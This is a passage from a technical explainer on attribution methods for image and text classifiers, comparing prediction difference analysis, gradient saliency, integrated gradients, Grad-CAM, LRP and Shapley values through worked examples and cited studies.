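where $h$ is the input or the values of some layer, $z$ is a unit in a later layer, and $g(z \mid h_{\setminus i})$ is the average activation of $z$ when $h_i$ is unknown. If a unit's activation is 4 on the intact image and averages 1 with a patch unknown, the patch scores +3. Red then marks pixels that activate the unit, and blue marks pixels that reduce its activation. These scores are not in bits, and a 3 for one unit is not comparable with a 3 for another.

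Zintgraf and colleagues drew such maps for the tabby cat at three depths of GoogLeNet. In the first convolutional layer, the maps showed where simple filters such as edge detectors responded. In a middle layer, they highlighted larger features, such as parts of the cat's face. In the last convolutional layer, few feature maps responded to the picture. Zintgraf and colleagues took this as a sign that these units are highly specialised.

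They identified the feature maps for animals' eyes and for backgrounds by comparing how each map responded to several images. They judged these labels by looking at only a few pictures, so an "eye detector" might respond equally well to buttons. A hidden unit's map also doesn't show whether the unit affected the final decision, as the text detector in Zeiler and Fergus's picture of a car illustrates.

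### A classifier of brain scans

Zintgraf and colleagues also applied PDA to brain scans of 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people from the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam. The scans recorded fractional anisotropy, which is sensitive to microscopic tissue damage and should on average be lower in patients. Each scan had 902,629 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and the researchers used 12 slices of each.

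Their classifier was a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a deep network. It multiplies each voxel by a fixed weight and converts the sum into a probability. They trained it on equal numbers from both groups by keeping only the first 70 patients. In ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on each tenth of the data after training it on the rest, it classified 69.3% of the 140 people correctly, or about 97, compared with about 70 expected from guessing.

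Neuroscientists often visualise such a classifier by plotting its weights. Zintgraf and colleagues found this plot considerably noisier than the PDA maps, with the relevant voxels more scattered. The weights are also the same for every person, whereas the PDA maps differed between people. In maps of four healthy people and four patients, all correctly classified, Zintgraf and colleagues saw distinct patterns for the two groups.

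Most of this follows from how the maps are built. In a logistic regression, if only voxel $i$ is unknown, its weight of evidence is approximately $w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)/\ln 2$, where $w_i$ is the voxel's regression weight and $\bar x_i$ is the value expected from its surroundings. The factor in brackets makes the map specific to the person. PDA removed patches of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels and averaged each voxel's score over up to 27 overlapping patches, which must account for some of the lower noise. Smoothing the plain weights would also have made them look less noisy.

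The colours may also partly explain the distinct patterns. Each map shows the evidence for that person's own class, so a voxel that pushed everyone's prediction towards "HIV" would be red in the patients' maps and blue in the healthy people's maps.

Zintgraf and colleagues present these results as a demonstration and "claim no medical validity" for them. They did not include a thorough assessment by medical experts, and they consider a better classifier necessary for clinical use. They assume that as a classifier improves, the explanations of its decisions come closer to the true difference between the classes. Because this classifier is wrong about three people in ten, a map can show what influenced a prediction, but it is poor evidence about what HIV does to the brain.

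### Signed maps in later medical work

Recent medical studies mostly use simpler kinds of removal than PDA, and they do not always keep the sign of the score. *Where to Predict in Retinal OCT?* (2026) studies classifiers that detect glaucoma in cross-sectional scans of the retina, and it removes parts of the network's internal representation instead of pixels. It keeps the sign, and a positive score means that removal lowers the glaucoma logit. Using the logit is less risky here than in a network with many classes, where all the logits can shift together without changing the probabilities. If a classifier has one logit and two possible answers, the logit is the log-odds, so any change in it changes the probabilities.

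*Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of prostate tissue slides, looked for faster substitutes for occlusion maps, in which negative regions count against cancer. A medical expert examined maps from two candidates, CAM and HiResCAM, for 87 slides without seeing the occlusion maps. He found that both detected the patterns that indicate cancer, but only CAM also detected the patterns of non-cancerous tissue, which are evidence against cancer.

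Other studies discard the sign. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) computes occlusion maps for the logit of a mammography classifier but evaluates only their positive part. This is reasonable when the aim is to see whether a map highlights a lesion. *Deep Learning Discrimination of Colorectal Cancer using Retinal Fundus Photographs* rescales every occlusion map to the range 0 to 1. A neutral score of 0 then becomes 0.25 in a map whose scores ran from −2 to +6, but 0.75 in one whose scores ran from −6 to +2. The same colour can therefore mean evidence for cancer in one patient and against it in another.

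*Signed Evidence Flow* (2026) argues for keeping the sign of each score. Scores of +3 and −1 have the same sum as +10 and −8, but the second prediction rests on much more conflicting evidence. Across several kinds of data, including healthcare data, the paper's measure of conflict helped identify likely errors on some tasks, beyond what the classifier's confidence already showed. The largest gains it highlights were on telescope and credit-card data. Its theorems assume that the scores add up to the classifier's decision, but PDA scores generally do not.

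### An objection to the negative evidence

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, question whether PDA's maps are specific to a class. They used images with several objects, for which the network spreads its probability over several classes. In one image, the PDA maps for "wine bottle", "tray" and "Persian cat" all highlighted features that Gu and Tresp considered irrelevant to the class. PDA also placed negative evidence on parts of the target object, whereas LIME and their own contextual variant of PDA placed it on the surroundings, where they thought it belonged.

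They distrust PDA here because removing a relevant feature may barely change the prediction if other evidence is enough to support it, and because the network may respond unreliably to the altered images, which are unlike its training data.

Gu and Tresp judge where negative evidence belongs partly by what seems plausible. Evidence against a class can lie on the object itself, as when a cat's face resembles another breed and so counts against "tabby cat". Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, similarly found that in VGG's map of a husky, the ears and nose were strong positive evidence and the forehead was strong negative evidence. This was true of both the original PDA and a faster version that replaces each patch once, with its expected content. Gu and Tresp show only a few images and do not measure how often negative evidence is misplaced.

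Zhou and Kainz also found signs that look unreliable. Their two versions gave opposite signs to feathers on a bee-eater's back. The husky's chest was negative only in the original version, but it also turned faintly negative in the faster one when they used the average of ten random samples as the replacement, so the chest's colour was probably sampling noise. Strong scores deserve more trust when both versions agree on them, although both versions rely on the same Gaussian model of patches and may share its errors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends repeating occlusion with several mask sizes to test its stability, which could also reveal signs that flip.

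The choice of output answers part of the objection. Gu and Tresp explained probabilities, and in a picture with several objects, raising the probability of one class lowers that of the others. A region that lowers the score for "Persian cat" can therefore count as evidence for "wine bottle", just as the elephant's ears counted for C. A logit map would show whether this happened. If a blue area on the target object is no longer blue in the logit map, it was probably evidence for another class. Gu and Tresp repeated an experiment with logits, but it tested whether predictions still hardly changed when parts of the image were removed, which was the case in some networks. They report no logit maps for the disputed images. Using log-odds instead of differences in probability would change the size of the scores but not their signs.

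Calibration addresses the worry about altered images. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) measured how well classifiers are calibrated when parts of the input are hidden. For a vision transformer with the hidden parts set to zero, the largest calibration error was 0.262. Ordinary temperature scaling, which Blücher and colleagues use, raised it to 0.306. Fitting separate temperatures for different amounts of hidden content lowered it to 0.008, and the resulting maps changed less when the input changed slightly.

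Such a correction can reverse the sign of a patch's score. Suppose a two-class network gives a probability of 0.90 for the intact image and 0.93 with a patch removed, so the patch scores −0.56 bits. If the network is overconfident on altered images and a temperature of 1.5 corrects this, the 0.93 becomes 0.85 and the score becomes +0.68 bits.

But this correction would help PDA little. A 10-by-10-pixel patch covers only 0.2% of a 224-by-224 image, so if temperatures were set for ten equal ranges of hidden content, the intact and altered images would get the same one. With two classes, a shared temperature divides both log-odds by the same number, which cannot change the sign of their difference. With more classes the sign can change, but only because the temperature alters how much each competing class counts. Decker and colleagues did not test whether their correction makes negative evidence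 more reliable.

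## What do gradient methods measure instead?

Gradient methods measure how steeply a class score rises or falls as each pixel changes, starting from the image as it is. The simplest one, gradient saliency, comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They begin with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how important it is. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates its logit $S_c$:

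$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + w \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The gradient $w$ serves as the weights. Each pixel has three colour values and therefore three slopes, and the map shows their largest absolute value. A pixel with slopes of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.5.

Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes all the slopes in one backward pass. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe each pixel's slope as a sum over every route from that pixel to the output. Each route contributes the product of the weights and activation slopes along it. The slope of a ReLU is 1 if its input is positive and 0 if it is negative, so a route contributes only if every ReLU on it has a positive input.

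Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the steepest slopes to lie on the object. They turned their maps into bounding boxes for a 2013 object-location contest and had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, but the contest measured the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

### What the sign of a gradient means

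A positive slope means that slightly increasing the pixel's value would raise the class score, and a negative slope means that slightly decreasing it would. The sign of the slope does not show whether the pixel's current value is evidence for the class. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball classifier. A dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background would have positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball".

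PDA would give both balls a positive score because it compares the actual pixels with their replacements. Suppose a pixel of the dark ball has a brightness of 0.1, its replacements average 0.5, and the slope is a constant −2. Replacing the pixel lowers the score by 0.8 on average, so the removal score is +0.8 while the gradient is −2.

Zintgraf and colleagues plotted only absolute gradients when they compared gradient saliency with PDA on 34 randomly chosen photographs because, they note, the sign of a partial derivative cannot be interpreted like the sign of a PDA score. Using absolute values avoids a misleading colour scheme, but the resulting map does not show which evidence is for a class and which is against it.

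The gradient's sign is more useful when the object always has the same colour. Smilkov and colleagues point out that MNIST digits are always white, so a positive gradient indicates support for the class. For ImageNet photographs, they got clearer pictures from the gradient's absolute value.

### Multiplying the gradient by the input

One way to recover a meaningful sign is to multiply each slope by the pixel's value, which gives the method called gradient times input:

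$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with two investments, one that returns 1.05 times the money put in and one that returns 10 times. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show where an investor should put the next dollar. But someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second gets $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. Gradient times input gives these two amounts, which show how much of the total came from each investment.

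Multiplying the gradient by the input treats zero as the absence of a feature. If black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball, however much the classifier relies on it. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that a sharp edge in the photograph can produce an edge on the map even if the gradients have none. Multiplication doesn't help where the function is flat either, because the gradient there is zero and so is the product. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) makes this objection and proposes a different backward pass, DeepLIFT, to address it.

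### Averaging gradients over many inputs

Raw gradient maps usually look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see and found that one pixel's slopes fluctuated strongly along the way, although the predicted class stayed the same. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

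$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_k).$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged by eye that the maps were consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw map might faithfully describe the network.

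SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, which gives the same result as averaging the score over those copies and then differentiating. It therefore explains a smoothed version of the network's score function. Like PDA, it averages over altered images, but it measures a slope rather than the effect of removing part of the image. The added noise can push pixel values outside their valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values.

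Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages along a path instead. The user picks a reference input $x'$, often a black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain. The earlier function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has zero gradient at $x = 2$. Along the path from 0 to 2, its slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. Integrated gradients can also assign credit when several features carry the same evidence, a case in which the plain gradient may be zero.

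The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. It follows from the chain rule, because the output's rate of change along the path is the sum of each slope times the corresponding distance, and integrating that rate gives the total change. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% for most networks, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking whether the scores add up and increasing the number of steps if they don't.

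Completeness allows scores to be stated as shares of a prediction. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one prediction and all other pairs for −3%. But completeness fixes only the total, and the split depends on the path. Suppose the function is the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the inputs go from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$. On the straight line, $x_1$ is always smaller, so it receives the whole score of 1. If $x_1$ is raised first and then $x_2$, the output changes only while $x_2$ is rising, so $x_2$ receives the whole score.

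Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values. Their uniqueness claims were not entirely correct. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites published counterexamples and offers new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Researchers continue to try other paths. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that these preserve completeness but may not treat identical features equally.

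### Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to larger parts of objects but still have a position in the image. It averages the gradient over each feature map $A^k$ to get one weight per map, and then adds up the maps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

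where $Z$ is the number of positions in a map. If a face detector has weight 2 and activation 3 at some position, and a grass detector has weight −1 and activation 4 there, the position scores 6 − 4 = 2.

In VGG the map has only 14 by 14 cells, each covering about 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph, but it is still specific to the class. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the map for each animal highlighted that animal. Selvaraju and colleagues found it very similar to an occlusion map, though it took far less computation. The final ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the map cannot show evidence against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues include this step because the maps located objects less accurately without it, but locating objects is again a test of plausibility.

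Averaging the gradients can give a position the wrong sign. Suppose a feature map has two positions, with activations of 4 and 0 and gradients of −1 and +3. The average gradient is +1, so the first position contributes +4, although more activation there would lower the class score. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so the first position contributes −4. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes HiResCAM as an attempt to make Grad-CAM more faithful.

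Guided backpropagation keeps the full resolution but changes the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, developed it to visualise what activates a unit in a network. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every inactive ReLU. Their version also blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative:

$$R^{(l)} = \mathbb{1}[z^{(l)} > 0]\;\mathbb{1}[R^{(l+1)} > 0]\;R^{(l+1)}.$$

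Here $z^{(l)}$ is the ReLU's input, $R^{(l+1)}$ is the signal from the layer above, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If two active units receive signals of +2 and −5 and both connect to the same pixel with weight 1, the gradient is −3, but guided backpropagation gives +2. Springenberg and colleagues say that the result is not a true gradient.

Guided backpropagation produces sharp maps, but they depend little on the chosen class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" in the dog-and-cat picture were nearly identical. Tests with randomised network weights examine this weakness more directly. To get detail in the right region, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the guided map by the Grad-CAM map. The combined map for "tiger cat" showed the cat's stripes, but the guided map for "boxer" would have shown much the same stripes.

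### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, also works backwards through the network, but it distributes the output itself instead of calculating slopes. It starts with the logit of the chosen class, called that unit's relevance, and each unit passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the rule is

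$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,r_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times its weight to unit $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. If a unit with relevance 8 received contributions of +6 and −2 and has no bias, it passes down +12 and −4. The total remains 8, apart from a small loss to $\epsilon$.

The constant $\epsilon$ matters when contributions nearly cancel. Without it, contributions of +50 and −49 would turn a relevance of 1 into scores of +50 and −49. *Robust Explainability* (2021) explains that $\epsilon$ absorbs some of the relevance in such cases.

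In a ReLU network, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input when $\epsilon$ is negligible. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves the equivalence for piecewise linear activations, if the calculation includes the biases. The scores match because LRP uses the ratio of a unit's output to its input where backpropagation uses the slope, and for a ReLU both are 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. For other activation functions, the ratio and the slope can differ greatly. At an input of 2, tanh has a slope of 0.07 but a ratio of 0.48. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for an input near zero, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule failed to produce meaningful maps for sigmoid networks.

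Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, and at $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ both return 1. If LRP leaves the biases out of the denominator, the first network gets scores of 1.5 and −0.5 and the second gets 2 and −1. If LRP includes the biases, both get 3 and −1, the same as gradient times input, but these scores add up to 2 instead of 1 because LRP assigns the remaining −1 to the biases. So the objection depends on which LRP rule one uses, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) advises researchers to justify their choice of rule for each layer.

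DeepLIFT uses a similar backward pass but measures each unit's activation relative to its activation on a reference input. Ancona and colleagues found that its scores correlated highly with integrated gradients on most of their tasks, so it can serve as a substitute that needs less computation. The exception was a network that multiplies units' activations together, where DeepLIFT's scores no longer add up correctly.

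### From the gradient to a PDA score

For a linear model $f$, the regression score of Blücher and colleagues already contains the gradient, because a feature's coefficient $w_i$ is its slope. If the features are independent, marginalising one replaces $x_i$ with its mean $\mu_i$ on average, and everything else cancels:

$$f(x) - E[f \mid x_{\setminus i}] = w_i(x_i - \mu_i).$$

This equals both the gradient times the feature's distance from its mean and the integrated gradient with the mean as the reference. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, including occlusion, give the same attributions when the model is linear and the reference is zero.

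Now let the function curve. Write $g$ and $h$ for the first and second derivatives of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ at the actual input, and $u$ for a replacement value with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. To second order, the output with the replacement is $f(x) + g(u - x_i) + \tfrac12 h(u - x_i)^2$. Averaging over $u$ and subtracting from $f(x)$ gives

$$f(x) - E[f \mid x_{\setminus i}] \approx g(x_i - \mu_i) - \tfrac12 h\left[(x_i - \mu_i)^2 + \sigma_i^2\right].$$

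The gradient supplies only the first term. The second term accounts for how the function curves between the actual value and the mean, and for the spread of the replacement values. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, the first term is 6 × 2 = 12 and the second is −8. The PDA difference is therefore 4, a third of the first term alone. When the replaced feature is a patch, the second term also includes every pair of pixels in it, so it captures some of their joint effect.

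The gap between the two methods can be large when a prediction is confident. Suppose a two-class network has log-odds of $10x - 3$, where $x$ is 1 if some decisive feature is present and 0 if not, and both values are equally common. With the feature present, the log-odds are 7, and the sigmoid function converts them to a probability $p$ of 0.999. The sigmoid's slope at that point is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001. Without the feature the probability is only 0.047, so marginalising over the feature gives an average probability of 0.523.

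| Output | Gradient × distance from mean | With second-order term | PDA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.476 |
| Log-odds (bits) | 7.2 | 7.2 | 10.0 |

The gradient of the probability underestimates the effect about a hundredfold, and the second-order term hardly helps, because removing the feature moves the input much too far for a local expansion to be accurate. Differentiating the log-odds instead removes most of the error, because they are linear here. The remaining gap, between 7.2 and 10.0 bits, arises because PDA averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. However, using log-odds only removes the flatness of the final sigmoid, so the gradient of the log-odds can still be close to zero if the network's earlier layers are saturated.

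The expansion also fails for a ReLU network's logits, which consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. An exact formula that covers this case is

$$f(x) - E[f \mid x_{\setminus i}] = E_u\big[(x_i - u)\,\bar g(u)\big],$$

where $\bar g(u)$ is the average slope as feature $i$ alone moves from $u$ to $x_i$. Ancona and colleagues give the version for occlusion, in which $u$ is always zero. A PDA difference is thus an average of many integrated gradients, each of which moves only one feature and starts from a different plausible value. Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the features together from one reference.

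### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

Most of these methods differentiate logits, which avoids the flat end of the softmax but creates another problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that one can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing any predicted probability. Add the same function $q(x)$ to every logit:

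$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + q(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde S_c(x) = \nabla S_c(x) + \nabla q(x).$$

Adding the same quantity $q$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If $q$ is 100 times the brightness of one corner pixel, the slope of every class's logit with respect to that pixel rises by 100, and the pixel will probably dominate every gradient map. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* uses this property to construct its altered classifier.

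The shift $q$ does not affect PDA on probabilities. It varies between altered images but is the same for all classes within each image, so the probabilities in the marginalisation sum and the weight of evidence do not change. PDA maps for logits do change, by $q(x) - E[q \mid x_{\setminus i}]$ for each feature. If the corner pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and its replacements average 0.5, its score increases by 30 for every class. Srinivas and Fleuret warn about the same effect in tests that delete pixels and track the logit, and recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead.

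Gradient methods can avoid the shift too, by differentiating something that depends only on the probabilities. For the log-odds of class $c$, the gradient is

$$\nabla S_c - \sum_{j \neq c} \frac{p_j}{1 - p_c}\,\nabla S_j,$$

in which $\nabla q$ cancels because the fractions add up to 1. This also avoids the near-zero slope of a confident probability. But it does not protect against small ripples. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_i)$ to a probability changes its value by at most 0.001 and its slope by up to 10, whereas a PDA difference would change by at most 0.002. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly show that the gradients of the training loss can diverge considerably while the loss itself does not.

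Their result does not explain why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also work as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so the gradient points towards a more typical example of the class. They trained an 18-layer network on small photographs in 100 classes to make this model match the real distribution of images more closely. The gradient maps became more structured, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. When they trained the network to match the distribution less closely, the maps became less structured. If they are right, a clear elephant on a logit-gradient map may partly show what elephants look like rather than which features separated "elephant" from other classes.

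### Gradients and relevance propagation on transformers

Many current image classifiers and almost all large language models are transformers. These divide the input into tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of words, and use attention to mix information between them. Plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients still work on transformers, since they need only a differentiable output. For text, these methods differentiate the output with respect to the list of numbers that represents each token, then combine the results into one score for each token. *DAVE* (2026) proposes a new gradient-based method for vision transformers and compares it with gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

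LRP needs more adaptation, partly because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If a unit multiplies 2 by 3, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12, twice the output. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses special rules for such operations. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses these rules to score the tokens of models that process both images and text. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to avoid rewriting LRP for every new architecture by running it over the elementary operations that software already records for backpropagation.

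*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to the mistakes of language models. It explains the difference between two tokens' logits, which cancels any shift common to all logits. The paper uses AttnLRP for its faithfulness, even though the method does not strictly conserve relevance from layer to layer. Conservation is a weak guarantee of faithfulness, since a rule could preserve the total relevance and still assign it to the wrong tokens.

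Results on vision transformers are uneven. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 earlier methods on 10 architectures by checking whether the highest-scoring point fell on the object. Every method failed on at least one family of architectures, and the original LRP could not run on any of the modern ones. Gradient methods ran on all 10, but their accuracy varied by as much as 0.3 between architectures. The paper promotes its own variant of LRP, and its test measures plausibility, so the results are better evidence that performance varies between architectures than of which method is most faithful.

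*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measured how much the maps change under small changes to the input. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had an instability score of 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on one vision transformer. On another transformer, it was as stable as Grad-CAM. A few images with extreme scores produced much of the 17.18 average, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

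Grad-CAM assumes feature maps with positions, so researchers adapt it for transformers by treating the patch tokens as positions. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), the adapted version did no better than random on a small vision transformer in a test that deletes the highest-scoring regions. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers without using gradients, did much better on the same network. Grad-CAM scored about as badly on the convolutional networks in that study, so the transformer architecture may not explain its poor result. On ImageNet photographs, *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) found that attention rollout came last of four methods in a similar test, behind LRP and two relatives of Grad-CAM.

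## What happens when several features carry the same evidence?

A network might recognise a zebra from the stripes on its head or those on its body. If either set is enough, removing one hardly changes the prediction. Researchers call this saturation. It affects both removal methods and gradient methods, because small changes also have no effect on a saturated prediction.

### Four methods on one small function

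*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* illustrates the problem with a tiny network that computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

Suppose two features are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 unless both are 0. If both are 1 in the input being explained, the output is 1, while the average output over the four possible inputs is 0.75.

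PDA gives both features a score of 0. Marginalising $x_1$ means averaging $f(0,1)$ and $f(1,1)$, which are both 1, so the output doesn't change, and the same holds for $x_2$. The gradient is also 0, because the features sum to 2, which is past the threshold at 1. Integrated gradients increases both features together from (0, 0). The output rises with a slope of 1 in each feature until both reach 0.5 and then stays flat, so each feature scores 0.5.

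The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of sharing a payoff among players. Here the players are features, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. One reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages over all orders. With $n$ features, this gives

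$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. In the example, the prediction is 0.75 with nothing known and 1 as soon as either feature is known. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.25 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.125.

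| Method | Score of each feature | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 0 | 0 | Loss when this feature alone becomes unknown |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Response to a very small change |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | Share of the rise from the reference output, 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.125 | 0.25 | Share of the rise from the average output, 0.75 |

The gap between 0.5 and 0.125 comes from the starting point. If unknown features were set to 0 instead of averaged over, the Shapley values would also be 0.5. Averaging integrated gradients over the four possible references gives 0.125, because only (0, 0) produces non-zero scores.

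Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide the score differently, even from the same starting point. In the earlier example, where the score is the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, integrated gradients gives the whole score of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.5 because it averages over the two orders of raising them. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

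The numbers in the table are calculated correctly. Either feature alone is sufficient for the output, so neither is necessary. But a PDA map that leaves both features blank looks the same as the map of a network that ignores them, which is a serious drawback for someone trying to find the evidence.

### The zebra experiment

Gu and Tresp looked for saturation in real networks, using a photograph of two zebras. They removed one zebra's head in one copy and part of a body in each of two others, then recorded the probability that each of five networks assigned to "zebra".

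| Network | Whole image | Without head | Without body part, copy 1 | Without body part, copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| VGG | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| Inception v3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | 0.9975 | 0.9987 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.9900 | 0.9873 |

All fifteen probabilities changed by less than 0.01, and four of them rose. Filling the gaps with random noise led to the same conclusion.

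When probabilities are this close to 1, subtracting them makes the networks look more saturated than they are. VGG's probability falls by only 0.0004, from 0.9999 to 0.9995, but its odds fall from 9,999 to 1,999. This drop is a weight of evidence of 2.3 bits, or about 0.5 bits after the Laplace correction. For AlexNet and Inception, four decimal places are too few to show whether the odds changed.

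Gu and Tresp therefore repeated the test with the logit of the correct class. They report, without giving figures, that saturation sometimes remained after they removed the softmax, for example in Inception and ResNet. The flat end of the softmax does not seem to fully explain the saturation, at least in those two networks.

Blücher and colleagues recommend temperature scaling for such cases, but if removing the zebra's head changes none of the logits, dividing them by a temperature cannot create a difference.

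One photograph does not show how common saturation is, and saturation is especially easy to find in a zebra because its stripes repeat over its whole body.

### Contextual PDA

Gu and Tresp's remedy, contextual PDA, keeps one feature and marginalises all the others. If $f(x_i)$ is the prediction from feature $i$ alone, the rest of the image contributes

$$R_{\setminus i} = f(x) - f(x_i).$$

The method divides this contribution equally among the other $n-1$ features. A feature's score is the sum of the shares it receives:

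$$r_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{R_{\setminus j}}{n-1}.$$

Gu and Tresp's example is a classifier that returns the largest of three features, each 0 or 1. At (1, 1, 0) it returns 1, and ordinary PDA gives all three features a score of 0. In the contextual version, $x_1$ alone is enough for a prediction of 1, so $R_{\setminus 1} = 0$, and likewise $R_{\setminus 2} = 0$. Gu and Tresp take the prediction from $x_3$ alone to be 0, so $R_{\setminus 3} = 1$. The method splits this equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, giving scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

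Taking that prediction to be 0 treats the unknown features as 0. Averaging over their possible values instead, with 0 and 1 equally likely, gives a prediction of 0.75 from $x_3$ alone. The scores then become 0.125, 0.125 and 0, which leaves the features in the same order.

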